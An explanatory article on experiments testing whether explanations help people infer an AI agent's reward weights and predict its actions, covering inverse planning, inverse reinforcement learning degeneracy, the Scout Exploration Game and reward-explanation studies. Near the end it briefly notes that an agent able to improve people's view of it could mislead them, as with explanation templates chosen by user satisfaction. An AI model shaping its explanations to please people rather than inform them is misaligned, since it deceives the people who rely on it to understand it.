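# Testing whether explanations help people infer an AI agent's values and predict its next actions

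## What it means to know an agent's values and to predict its actions

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. It usually has several goals, and they conflict. For example, a self-driving car that keeps more distance from other cars arrives later. The agent's actions depend on how much weight each goal carries, but the people who ride in the car or work beside a robot cannot see those weights. Researchers in robotics, psychology and explainable AI (the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people) have run experiments on whether people can infer the weights, whether they can predict the agent's next action, and whether an explanation helps them more than watching the agent does.

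In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn. Speeding up to merge in front of another car would be unsafe, so it brakes suddenly and merges behind. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency expects the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Huang and colleagues conclude that people who understand what a robot is optimising can anticipate its actions even in situations they have never seen. This is often true, but someone can know an agent's values and still fail to predict its actions, or predict its actions without knowing its values, so experimenters need to measure the two separately.

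### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is everything about the present situation that bears on the agent's choice. In a maze, it includes the positions of the walls, the goal objects and the agent. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Under some policies, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. Under others, it picks at random with fixed probabilities, so an observer may see it take different actions in the same state.

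A *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes for the agent. In many experiments it is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities such as minutes saved or gold collected. The agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Huang and colleagues note that this form can represent any reward function, since a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. Complicated features can be hard to understand, though, and a list of weights is of little use to a person who cannot tell what the features stand for.

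Rewards often arrive late, so an action that earns nothing immediately, such as the first step towards a distant pile of gold, may still be the best one. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Reward Machines* (2020), a technical paper on the structure of reward functions, points out that an agent that has the Q-values of the best possible policy needs no further planning, because it can always take the action with the highest Q-value.

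The phrase *value function* has two senses. In reinforcement learning, it means an amount of expected reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the cumulative reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards under a given policy, and *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, counts the Q-value as a second type of value function. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a person directs a team of robot scouts, and uses "value function" to mean the relative importance of the team's goals, written as percentages that sum to 100%. From here on, "value function" means the relative weights that an agent currently gives to its goals, such as 40% for time and 60% for gold, whether or not the agent feels or wants anything. These weights stay the same as the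 agent walks from one square to the next, while the expected future reward changes at every step.

### From actions back to weights

An agent chooses actions to achieve its goals, and an observer who sees the actions has to infer the goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by assuming that the agent is roughly rational and asking which goal would make its actions sensible. The proposal has two parts, a rule for how the agent chooses actions and a rule for how the observer learns the agent's goals from those actions.

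The choice rule allows for mistakes. The agent takes better actions more often, without always taking the best one:

P(action | weights) ∝ exp(β × weighted features of the action)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The number β (beta) sets how consistent the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to choosing the best action every time. When an action has later consequences, its Q-value replaces the immediate features.

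The learning rule is Bayes' rule. The observer begins with some belief about the weights, the prior, and multiplies the probability of each candidate by how well that candidate accounts for what the agent did:

P(weights | actions) ∝ P(actions | weights) × P(weights)

In Baker and colleagues' experiments, the unknown was the agent's destination. Huang and colleagues apply the same update to weights. They also arrive at the exponential formula, but they attribute errors to the observer instead of the agent. Their robot never makes a mistake, and the observer cannot tell the best path from a nearly best one. Both assumptions lead to the same equation, so β can describe either how reliably the agent chooses the best path or how well the observer can recognize it.

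For example, an agent may have to choose between route A, which saves 4 minutes, and route B, which collects 2 gold bars. If the agent's weight on time is w and its weight on gold is 1 − w, route A scores 4w and route B scores 2(1 − w). Route A is better whenever w is greater than 1/3.

Suppose an observer considers two candidates, w = 0.4 and w = 0.9, equally likely at the start, and the agent then takes A. A is the better action under both candidates, so if the agent never makes mistakes, the observer learns nothing about which is right. If β is 1, the observer learns a little, because an agent with w = 0.9 takes A about 97% of the time and an agent with w = 0.4 takes it about 60% of the time. Seeing A once therefore raises the probability that w = 0.9 from 0.50 to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.60), or about 0.62.

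Now the map changes, and route A saves only 1 minute. The threshold for taking A rises to 2/3, and the candidates part ways.

| Map | Weight on time | Score of A | Score of B | Better route | Chance of A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saves 4 minutes | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | A | 60% |
| A saves 4 minutes | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.2 | A | 97% |
| A saves 1 minute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | B | 31% |
| A saves 1 minute | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A | 67% |

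To predict the agent's route on the new map, the observer averages the last two rows, weighted by the current belief in each candidate. Baker and colleagues use the same averaging step. With beliefs of 0.62 and 0.38, route A has a 53% chance, so even an observer who has done everything right can predict the route only slightly better than chance.

How much an observer learns from watching more trips depends on how consistent the agent is and which situations it meets. If β is 1, an agent with w = 0.4 takes route B on the old map on about four trips in ten, and an agent with w = 0.9 does so on about three in a hundred, so a couple of weeks of daily trips would usually tell them apart. Trips on the old map reveal much less about a very consistent agent. At β = 10, seeing the agent take route A once on the old map leaves the probability that w = 0.9 at about 0.50, while seeing it take A once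 on the new map raises that probability above 0.999.

### How well people do it

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the dot went around the end of a wall. When the wall was solid, participants rated the two goals beyond it about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they rated the goal on the far side of the gap less likely, presumably because an agent heading there would have gone straight through. The dot's path was the same in both cases, so the ratings differed because of a route the dot didn't take, just as the score of route B makes a difference in the example above.

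The experimenters compared several versions of their model with the average ratings. A version in which the agent can change its goal on the way reached a correlation of 0.97, but a crude rule that inferred the goal only from the direction of the dot's latest step reached 0.96. The dot's goal was clear enough on most paths that any reasonable method would have identified it. The full model was most useful on trials where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

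In the third experiment, which tested prediction, 23 participants saw complete paths and then rated which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting point. Some of the paths repeatedly detoured through the same square, which suggests an intermediate goal. A model that could represent such goals correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.96, compared with −0.03 for a model limited to one fixed goal and 0.54 for versions in which the goal could change at any time. To predict the agent as people did, a model had to represent the right kind of goal. The maze stayed the same throughout, but in an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had applied the method to prediction when the environment changes.

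These correlations show that people's averaged judgments resemble those of an ideal observer, but not how often an individual is right about an agent. The mazes also made inference easier, because participants saw the whole map, were told that the dots were intelligent creatures, and did not have to estimate how much of one good an agent would give up for another. Baker and colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved to read each other's movements through space almost optimally. Most of the later experiments involve trade-offs between time, gold and safety, which may be much harder to read.

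Inferring a reward function from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the reward function leads to the behaviour. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three standard assumptions: that the agent is optimal, that it follows the noisy exponential rule (known as Boltzmann rationality), or that it maximises causal entropy, a related model of partly random choice. All three can be wrong about a particular agent. If the agent's outdated map lacks route B, it will take A whatever its weights are, and an observer who does not know about the map will infer that the agent cares about time.

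### Why the two kinds of knowledge come apart

The same problem arises when machines infer an agent's values. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that the answer is almost never unique, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying every weight by ten also leaves the best action unchanged. Requiring the weights to sum to 1, as Yuan and colleagues do, rules out both cases but still leaves the range between 1/3 and 1 in the two-route example. Ng and Russell chose, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This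 tie-break gives a machine a definite answer, but the agent's real weights may be different.

More data of the same sort does not cure the problem. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward function remains out of reach even for an observer with perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour. They show a way out for agents whose choices include a regulated amount of randomness: the observer needs to see the same reward function at work under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. The second map in the example does this job on a small scale. Huang and colleagues describe the reverse case, a car alone on an empty highway. It keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between safety and speed, and a passenger could ride in it for hours without learning how it merges.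 (Choosing revealing situations on purpose is a teaching method in its own right.)

Correct predictions therefore do not prove that a person has inferred the agent's values correctly. A person who believes that w is 0.9 when it is 0.4 will predict route A on the old map and be right every time the agent acts consistently. So will a person who has no view of the weights and expects the agent to repeat what it did yesterday. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make use of the same fact. Their algorithm uses an expert's demonstrations to produce a policy that performs nearly as well by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for someone who only wants the task done, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the agent will do when conditions change.

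A person can just as easily know the agent's values and fail to predict its actions. Suppose a person knows that the agent gives a weight of 0.4 to time and 0.6 to gold. On the old map, the agent still chooses the faster route, because saving four minutes is worth 1.6 (4 × 0.4) and collecting two gold bars is worth only 1.2 (2 × 0.6). A person who skips this arithmetic may wrongly predict that the agent will go for the gold because it gives gold more weight. Another person may be good at arithmetic but not know whether route A currently saves four minutes or one. With these weights, the agent takes route A if it saves four minutes but not if it saves one, so this person can't predict the choice from the weights alone.

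In a game with hundreds of possible positions, working out the best action requires planning, and few people can do much of it in their heads. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, raise this as a drawback of the most direct explanation, which is to show people the full reward function. People may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into an optimal plan. Sanneman and Shah were proposing an experiment, so this concern was reasonable but not yet supported by data. To account for it, they proposed two tests of whether people know the features and weights and two of whether they can work out the right behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the person either picks the best of several paths or demonstrates the path that would be best for the robot.

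Researchers do not entirely agree on which of these counts as understanding. Huang and colleagues require only that people have an implicit, qualitative sense of the trade-offs a robot makes, not that they can write down the equation or assign the right reward to an action. By that standard, a passenger who reliably predicts the braking understands the car, whatever she says about its priorities. The standard is sensible as long as the test situations vary enough to catch someone who predicts well for the wrong reasons. Yuan and colleagues set a different target. The person in their game has to correct the robots' estimate of her own priorities, so she needs some idea of what that estimate currently is.

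### What an explanation could add

Experimenters therefore use two kinds of test. In a *value-inference test*, people state, rank or pick out the agent's goals or weights, and the experimenters score their answers against the true ones. In an *action-prediction test*, people say what the agent will do next, and the experimenters compare this with what it does. Both tests probe the person's *mental model*, which is their internal picture, good or bad, of how the agent works. People form mental models just by watching the agent, though Huang and colleagues warn that this can take a long time.

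In these experiments, an *explanation* is any added information meant to show why the agent acts as it does. It may be a sentence, a chart, a heat map or a selection of examples. Researchers usually compare it with *bare behaviour*, the agent's actions shown without an explanation. Without that comparison, a good score is little evidence that the explanation helped, since participants might have done as well just by watching the agent.

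The two-route example suggests that how much a message reveals about an agent's values depends heavily on its content. Suppose that w is 0.4 and the agent has just taken route A on the old map. Three possible messages differ in how much they reveal about w, though a reader might find them equally helpful. The first is that A was the better choice because it saves four minutes. This would also be true if w were 0.9, so it doesn't help the reader tell the two values apart. The second is that two gold bars were not worth four minutes. This implies that w is above 1/3, which a consistent agent's choice of A had already revealed. The third is that three gold bars would have made B the better route. At w = 0.4, three bars are worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is more than the 1.6 for saving four minutes. At w = 0.9, the bars would be worth only 0.3, against 3.6 for the time saved. The third message therefore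 rules out 0.9 and, together with the choice of A, shows that w is between 1/3 and 3/7.

Explanations can also help with different steps in getting from an agent's weights to its actions. Some state the weights. Others name the features, which matters because Huang and colleagues' model assumes that the observer already knows them. If people see the Q-value of each available action, they don't have to do the planning themselves, so their predictions could improve even if they learn nothing about how the agent would act on another map. A stricter version of the action-prediction test, the *held-out test*, therefore removes the explanation and uses situations the person has not seen.

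An explanation may also be useful even if it contains no new information. People do not extract everything that an ideal observer could from what they see, and a sentence that mentions the route not taken may help them use evidence that was already on the screen. The experiments test whether adding an explanation helps people who can also watch the agent act to estimate its weights more accurately and better predict what it will do next.

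## A game in which people estimate what robot scouts currently value

An agent's weights change as it learns from a person, so the person has to keep revising her estimate of them. Yuan and colleagues studied this situation with a game in which participants commanded three simulated robots that were trying to work out what the participant wanted. Every other round, participants estimated the robots' current weights. By the end of the game, participants who received explanations from the robots estimated the weights more accurately than those who did not. However, the robots that gave explanations had also learned more from their commanders, which may have made those robots' weights easier to guess.

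### The game

The Scout Exploration Game is played on a 20-by-20 tile map. Three robot scouts have to find a safe path from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the upper left, and they can see what a tile holds only when they are near it. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks.

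Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights for the four goals and randomly assigned one set to each participant as her mission. One goal dominates in four of the sets, two goals are equally important in two, and the last set gives weight to everything except gold. The participant knows these true weights but cannot tell them to the scouts or steer the scouts. The scouts act on the map without knowing the weights, and they begin by assuming 25% for each goal.

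In each round, the three scouts each propose a path, and the participant accepts or rejects each one. The scouts then revise their estimate of her weights and move. A scout follows an accepted path as far as the map allows. After a rejection, it makes a new plan with the revised weights and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule because a participant who could keep rejecting paths until she saw one she liked would in effect be steering the scouts herself. Games lasted about 16 rounds on average.

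The scouts always propose the plan that scores best under their current weights. Many learning systems instead ask the question whose answer would be most informative. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because they expected it to make the scouts look unreliable, since the most informative proposal is usually also the one the scouts are least sure about. Proposing the best plan also gives the participant evidence about the scouts' weights. If her mission is mainly about bombs and all three scouts plan to walk past suspicious devices, she can see that their weights don't match her priorities.

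Even without an explanation, an ideal observer could learn a lot about the scouts' weights from their proposals. This would be much harder for a person, who would have to judge which weights make a proposed path the best one available. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10^126 possible sequences, compared with 10^123 for chess.

### How the scouts learn from acceptances and rejections

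The scouts assume that the participant chooses by the noisy exponential rule. For each proposal, they compare the weighted score of the team's plans that include the path with the score of the plans that leave it out. In simple form:

P(accept) = exp(β × score with the path) / [exp(β × score with the path) + exp(β × score without it)]

Suppose including a path raises the gold score by 2 and lowers the time score by 1, and β is 1. If every goal has a weight of 25%, the path adds 2 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 to the total, and the scouts estimate a 56% probability that the participant will accept it. If she rejects it, they lower the weight on gold and raise the weight on time. The size of the change depends on how unexpected her answer was and on a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights would become about 20.1% for gold, 28.5% for time and 25.7% for each of the other two goals.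 Those last two weights rise slightly, although her answer had nothing to do with them, because the four weights must sum to 100%.

This is a literal reading of the feedback, in which the participant judges each path on its merits. Yuan and colleagues add a teaching-aware reading, in which the participant knows that the scouts are learning and so may choose her answers partly to correct them. Yuan and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, in which someone who says she likes her coffee warm implies that she doesn't like it hot, because otherwise she would have said "hot".

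Three proposals allow eight combinations of acceptance and rejection. The scouts calculate where the literal reading would have moved their weights under each of the eight, and they assume that the participant tends to choose a combination that brings them closer to the truth:

P(feedback) ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance between the updated weights and the true weights)

The number β₂ sets how reliably she picks the most instructive combination. The scouts then shift their weights a little further in the direction that distinguishes her answer from the others she could have given. The formula contains the true weights, which the scouts do not know, so they substitute the result of the literal reading. An error in that result can carry over into the teaching-aware step. All participants played with scouts that used both readings, so the experiment with people cannot show how much the teaching-aware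 reading adds.

### What the three groups saw

The participants, psychology students at two University of California campuses, played in a web browser for course credit. Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned them to a proposal-only group, a brief-explanation group or a full-explanation group.

The proposal-only group came closest to seeing only the scouts' behaviour. Its participants saw each path on the map with a neutral sentence, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." In the brief-explanation group, the sentence also gave a reason, for example that the path was in the top 1% of the sampled paths for saving time. The full-explanation group saw the brief reason and a longer account of what the scouts would gain and give up, for example that a scout was prioritising saving time over exploring the map and collecting gold. The longer account also described how the scouts'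 weights were changing.

The brief reason reveals little about the weights behind the choice, like the message in the two-route example that route A saves four minutes. The longer explanation includes the goals that were outweighed, so a participant can tell that the scouts currently value time over gold, at least for the amounts involved.

A program generated these explanations from templates. After every round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the scouts' communication, and the program used the ratings to choose templates for later rounds. It also shortened messages it had delivered before. People can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them little, so this procedure may not select the explanations that best convey the scouts' weights.

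After every second round, participants set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' weights currently were. The sliders always summed to 100%, so moving one changed the others in proportion unless the participant had locked them. The scouts' weights were an estimate of the participant's own weights, so participants were judging how the scouts had estimated their values. The scouts did not use these answers. Every five rounds, participants also answered questions about their trust in the scouts and an attention-check question.

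Before playing, 167 students passed a test on the rules. Yuan and colleagues removed 19 who failed an attention check, then 13 whose results were statistical outliers. They analyzed the remaining 135 students, 45 in each group.

### How the experimenters scored the estimates

Yuan and colleagues scored the estimates with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Four goals make six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. For example, the true weights might be 50% for time, 25% for exploration, 15% for bombs and 10% for gold, while the scouts' estimates are 40%, 30%, 14% and 16%. Only bombs and gold are in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and random guesses average 0.

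Tau doesn't measure how far apart the weights are, which can matter a great deal for prediction. In the two-route example, agents with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 on time both rank time above gold. On the second map, where the threshold is 2/3, the first agent should take route B and the second should take route A. A participant could therefore rank the scouts' goals perfectly and still mispredict their path.

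Ties are another difficulty, because neither order is correct when two goals have equal weight. The scouts begin with all four goals at 25%, so participants have no ranking to discover at first, and in the first few rounds the ranking depends on small differences. Low early scores therefore do not necessarily mean that participants were paying little attention to the scouts.

### What the scouts learned about the participants

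Yuan and colleagues measured alignment in both directions. Tau for the scouts' estimates of the participants' true weights was about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the brief-explanation group and 0.5 in the full-explanation group. If there are no ties, these values mean that the scouts ordered 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of weights correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The scouts improved over the game in all three groups. The groups differed a quarter of the way through and still differed at the end. Since every scout used the same learning procedure, the difference must have come from the participants' answers. Participants who knew why a scout had proposed a path were apparently better at accepting the paths that suited their mission and rejecting the rest.

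The difference between the brief-explanation and full-explanation groups was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the map and the three scouts to use the extra detail. Alternatively, they suggest, the detail may have been useless for choosing a response, because each round offered only eight and a participant can often find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts.

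### What the participants learned about the scouts

The sliders tested the other direction, value inference. In the proposal-only group, participants' estimates of the scouts' weights showed no sign of improvement between the beginning and end of the game (p = 0.776). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. Participants' estimates did improve with brief explanations (p = 0.002) and with full ones (p = 0.007).

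The full-explanation group was ahead of both other groups from halfway through the game. The brief-explanation group was ahead of the proposal-only group only at the end (p = 0.026). People's estimates settled 50% of the way through the game with full explanations and 75% of the way through with brief ones. The scouts' own estimates had settled by 25%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty understanding robots' intentions just from watching them, and that explanations are central to revealing them.

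In the second half of the game, the full-explanation group led the proposal-only group by about 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap for an experiment of this kind. It led the brief-explanation group by about half a standard deviation. These are rough estimates based on the test statistics.

The smaller gap is also less certain. Yuan and colleagues compared three pairs of groups at several points in the game and treated any p-value of 0.05 or less as significant. A common precaution with three comparisons is to divide the threshold by three, to about 0.017. The full-explanation group's lead over the proposal-only group meets this stricter threshold each time (p < 0.001), but its lead over the brief-explanation group does not (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031). The brief-explanation group's late lead over the proposal-only group does not meet it either.

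Participants in all three groups trusted the scouts about equally, as measured by how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to do harm. Yuan and colleagues think explanations may have had little effect on trust because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. A person can also understand a robot better without trusting it more, for example if she learns that it has misunderstood her.

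Participants judged the paths that the scouts proposed, but the experiment did not test whether they could predict a path before seeing it. The same laboratory had tested prediction in an earlier study with a bottle-opening robot. Yuan and colleagues also left for future work the question of whether better alignment improves the team's performance. Their results are therefore evidence about whether explanations help people estimate an agent's weights, but not about whether knowing those weights helps people predict its actions.

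### Did participants work out the scouts' weights?

A participant could score well on the sliders without learning anything about the scouts, by entering her own weights and assuming that the scouts had understood her. Answering with one's own values when asked about another's is called projection. It takes little effort in this game because the true weights appear on screen beside the map, according to *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a dissertation by one of the study's authors. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss projection, and the analysis that follows is not theirs.

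The score for projection depends on how well the scouts have learned. Take the true weights from the earlier example and two teams of scouts, one of which has understood the participant better than the other:

| | Time | Exploration | Bombs | Gold | Tau for a participant who enters the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | |
| Scouts that have learned well | 40% | 30% | 14% | 16% | 0.67 |
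| Scouts that have learned poorly | 20% | 35% | 15% | 30% | 0 |

The participant gives the same answer in both games and knows equally little about the scouts in each. She scores higher in the first game because the scouts' values have moved closer to her answer.

When a participant projects, the tau for her estimate of the scouts equals the tau for the scouts' estimate of her, because both compare the same two sets of weights. If everyone had projected, the average scores on the slider test would have been about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the same as the scores for the scouts' learning. The explanation groups would have scored higher even if no participant had learned anything about the scouts.

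The timing of the results suggests that participants did not just project their own values onto the scouts throughout the game. A quarter of the way through, the scouts' alignment already differed sharply between the groups. With pure projection, the participants' estimates would have differed just as much at that point, but Yuan and colleagues report a difference only from the halfway point. The scouts in the proposal-only group also improved over the game (p = 0.007), so projection should have improved that group's slider scores somewhat, but they did not improve. This is weaker evidence, because the scouts improved less in that group than in the others, and a small improvement in slider scores might not have shown up among so few participants.

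A mixture of strategies could still explain the delay. Early on, a participant might assume that the scouts know little about her and set the sliders close to equal. After a dozen rounds of feedback, she might assume that they have learned her weights and enter those instead. Her score would then rise some time after the scouts had learned, and it would rise further in the groups where they had learned more. She would have formed a belief about how fast the scouts learn without inferring their weights from what they did.

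The same problem affects the conclusion that watching the scouts is not enough to infer their values. The scouts learn from the participant, so the three groups were estimating different values. Weights that have drifted from the participant's mission may be harder to guess than weights that match it, and the proposal-only group had more scouts with drifted weights. Its participants may have read behaviour as well as the others but faced a harder test.

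Projection does less to explain why the full-explanation group outscored the brief-explanation group. The scouts' alignment did not differ significantly between these two groups, so participants who projected would have scored about the same in both. The full explanations more likely helped because they contained much of the answer. They described how the scouts' weights were changing, so a participant who read that the scouts now gave more weight to time could move the time slider up. The sliders therefore partly tested whether participants had read and remembered the panel.

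This result is useful to a designer who wants users to know what a robot currently values, since telling them seems to work. It does not show that explanations help people draw better conclusions from the robot's behaviour, or that participants would have kept their advantage after the panel was removed. Yuan and colleagues did not run a held-out test without explanations.

Participants with full explanations also spent longer on the game, averaging 32.3 minutes, compared with 22.5 minutes with brief explanations and 20.8 minutes in the proposal-only group. The number of rounds was similar, so each round took about two minutes with full explanations and less than a minute and a half in the other groups. Some of the extra time must have gone into reading, but participants may also have studied the map and the proposals more carefully. Time cannot explain the gains from brief explanations,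 which added less than two minutes to the whole game.

The removal of outliers adds some further uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues excluded participants whose alignment scores, at any point in the game, lay far outside the middle half of the scores, so they selected participants on the outcome they were measuring. Removing extreme scores narrows the spread within each group, which makes the differences between groups look more reliable. They removed four people from the proposal-only group, two from the brief-explanation group and seven from the full-explanation group. If those seven had unusually low scores, removing them would have raised the average of the group that scored highest, but Yuan and colleagues do not report whether the excluded scores were high or low.

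Some estimates were also missing. Judging by the degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of people in each test, the start-to-end comparisons included only 39 participants from the proposal-only group and 40 from the full-explanation group, but all 45 from the brief-explanation group. These problems are unlikely to erase a gap of one standard deviation, but they could matter for a gap half that size.

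### Follow-up work

Yuan and colleagues placed their data in a public archive as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), so other researchers could investigate some of these questions. They could select the rounds in which the scouts' weights differed most from the participant's own and check which of the two her slider settings resembled more. Settings closer to the scouts' weights would be good evidence that she had inferred their values, or at least read carefully, while settings closer to her own would suggest projection. Researchers could also restore the 13 outliers to see whether the differences between the groups remain. No reanalysis or replication seems to have appeared yet.

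This may be partly because research groups rarely share tasks. Gao observes that researchers tend to evaluate human-machine interaction on tasks they designed themselves, and calls for standard ones. Experiments with people are also uncommon in research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of that research, highlights two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system in a way relevant to alignment, and calls for more such work. One of the two studies is by Sanneman and Shah.

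A more recent algorithm shows how a person could properly track changing weights. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier models for assuming that a person can directly see what a robot believes about her preferences. In their model, the person has to estimate this with a particle filter, a method for following a hidden quantity that changes over time. She starts with many guesses about what the robot believes. After each exchange, she updates every guess as the robot would have updated its belief. She then looks at the robot's next action, keeps more copies of the guesses that made this action likely, and drops many of the others.

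In the scout game, an observer could do this by working out how the last three answers should have shifted the scouts' weights, then checking the result against the next three proposals. She would notice when the scouts had misread her, so she would not need to project her own values onto them. Li and colleagues report that their method brings the human's and robot's beliefs closer together. However, their model represents the human with the noisy exponential rule, so the result does not show that real people track a robot's beliefs this way, or that an explanation would help them do it.

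Two studies from 2026 involve people but concentrate on what the robot learns. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot arm whose reward function does not clearly specify one feature, such as how to behave around a laptop or a person. The robot asks participants for demonstrations that would correct it. It either gives no context, first performs a movement based on what it has learned so far so that people can see its mistakes, or explains which feature is unclear. This is close to comparing explanation with behaviour alone, but the objective measure is how well the robot then performs under the true reward function. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar measure for a robot that asks people which of its possible movements they prefer. Participants also rate how well they understand the purpose of the questions, but this rating does not test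 what they know about the robot's weights.

In all of these experiments, the person's own goals stay fixed while the robot learns. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that people's expectations and values also change in response to what a robot does, and that the robot should model this. In a small case study, students were told to steer a four-legged robot in either a "competent" or an "incompetent" manner, and observers who did not know the instruction rated the robot's competence. The ratings correlated with the instruction at 0.69, which suggests that people can judge a robot's competence from its movements alone, but competence is simpler to judge than the relative weights of four goals. Tsoi and colleagues also warn that an agent that can improve a person's view of it can mislead that person by the same means. This risk is relevant to any system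 that adjusts what it tells people according to how satisfied they are, as the scouts' explanation program does.

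## Telling people the reward function itself

In the scout game, participants estimated the robots' weights best when a panel described how those weights were changing. A designer could go further and show people the whole reward function, with every feature and its weight. People would then not need to infer the weights from behaviour, so few other explanations should do better on a value-inference test. It is less clear that seeing the full function would help people predict the agent's actions, and a long list of weights may be more than they can use.

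Sanneman and Shah planned an experiment to compare this approach with five others. They published the results of such a comparison a year later, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022).

### Six kinds of explanation

Sanneman and Shah separate three techniques that describe the reward function's features and weights from three that show what an agent does because of them. The examples below use an imaginary delivery robot whose reward depends on time, battery use, noise and its distance from people.

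| Technique | What the person receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Describing the weights** | | |
| Full reward function | Every feature and its weight | Distance from people 40%, time 30%, battery 20%, noise 10% |
| Feature subset | Only the most important features | Distance from people 40%, time 30% |
| Abstraction | Broader concepts that combine several features | Consideration for people 50%, efficiency 50% |
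| **Showing the behaviour** | | |
| Demonstrations | Whole paths | The robot's best and worst routes across a lobby |
| Policy summary | The agent's actions in a few important situations | What the robot does when someone steps in front of it |
| Reward decomposition | The expected reward for each action, split by source | Bars for "wait" and "go around", divided among the four features |

The shorter descriptions leave out details. From the abstraction in the table, a person learns that the robot gives equal weight to people and efficiency, but not that it gives distance four times as much weight as noise. For policy summaries, Sanneman and Shah count a situation as important if the Q-values of the best and worst actions are far apart, so that a mistake there would greatly reduce the robot's expected reward.

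Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the weights to work best in simple domains and displays of behaviour to work best in complex ones. A domain could be complex because the reward function has many features, those features are hard for people to interpret, or the environment is large. They also planned to give people a second task in some scenarios, which they expected to reduce understanding without changing which kind of explanation worked best. The planned domains ranged from a simple grid to Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The hardest combined a navigation problem, which involved avoiding threats and reaching waypoints, with monitoring a second robot as it crossed rocky ground.

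### Scoring what people understood

The proposal included four tests. In the free-response test, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and the experimenters convert each answer into a list of features and comparisons between their weights. In feature sub-selection, people choose from a list that includes features the robot does not use, and they assign weights to their choices. Both tests have the same scoring formula:

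score = items in both lists / items in either list

An item is a feature or a comparison such as "gold matters more than time". Like Kendall's tau in the scout game, the score depends on which weights are larger, not on how much larger they are. Extra features also lower the score sharply. Suppose an agent cares about gold first and time second, which makes three items. A person who answers "time, then gold, then safety" names both real features but adds a false feature and three false comparisons. Her list and the true one share two of their seven distinct items, so she scores 0.29. Someone who says only "gold" scores 0.33.

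In the two behaviour tests, people either demonstrate the best path or pick it from several. When they pick (preference elicitation), their score is the proportion of correct choices. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose the questions that would reveal most about the weights a person had in mind. In the two-route example, they would ask about the second map, because people who believe the weight on time is 0.4 and people who believe it is 0.9 would both choose route A on the first.

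For the path that people demonstrate themselves (best demonstration), the proposal used this formula:

score = 1 − (reward of best path − reward of person's path) / reward of best path

This formula can give a high score to a poor choice. On the first map, an agent with a weight of 0.4 on time gets 1.6 from route A and 1.2 from route B. A person who chooses B scores 0.75, although she has picked the worse of only two routes. The formula also gives misleading scores when rewards are negative. If the best path is worth −2 and the person's path is worth −4, she scores 2, which is higher than the score for a perfect answer.

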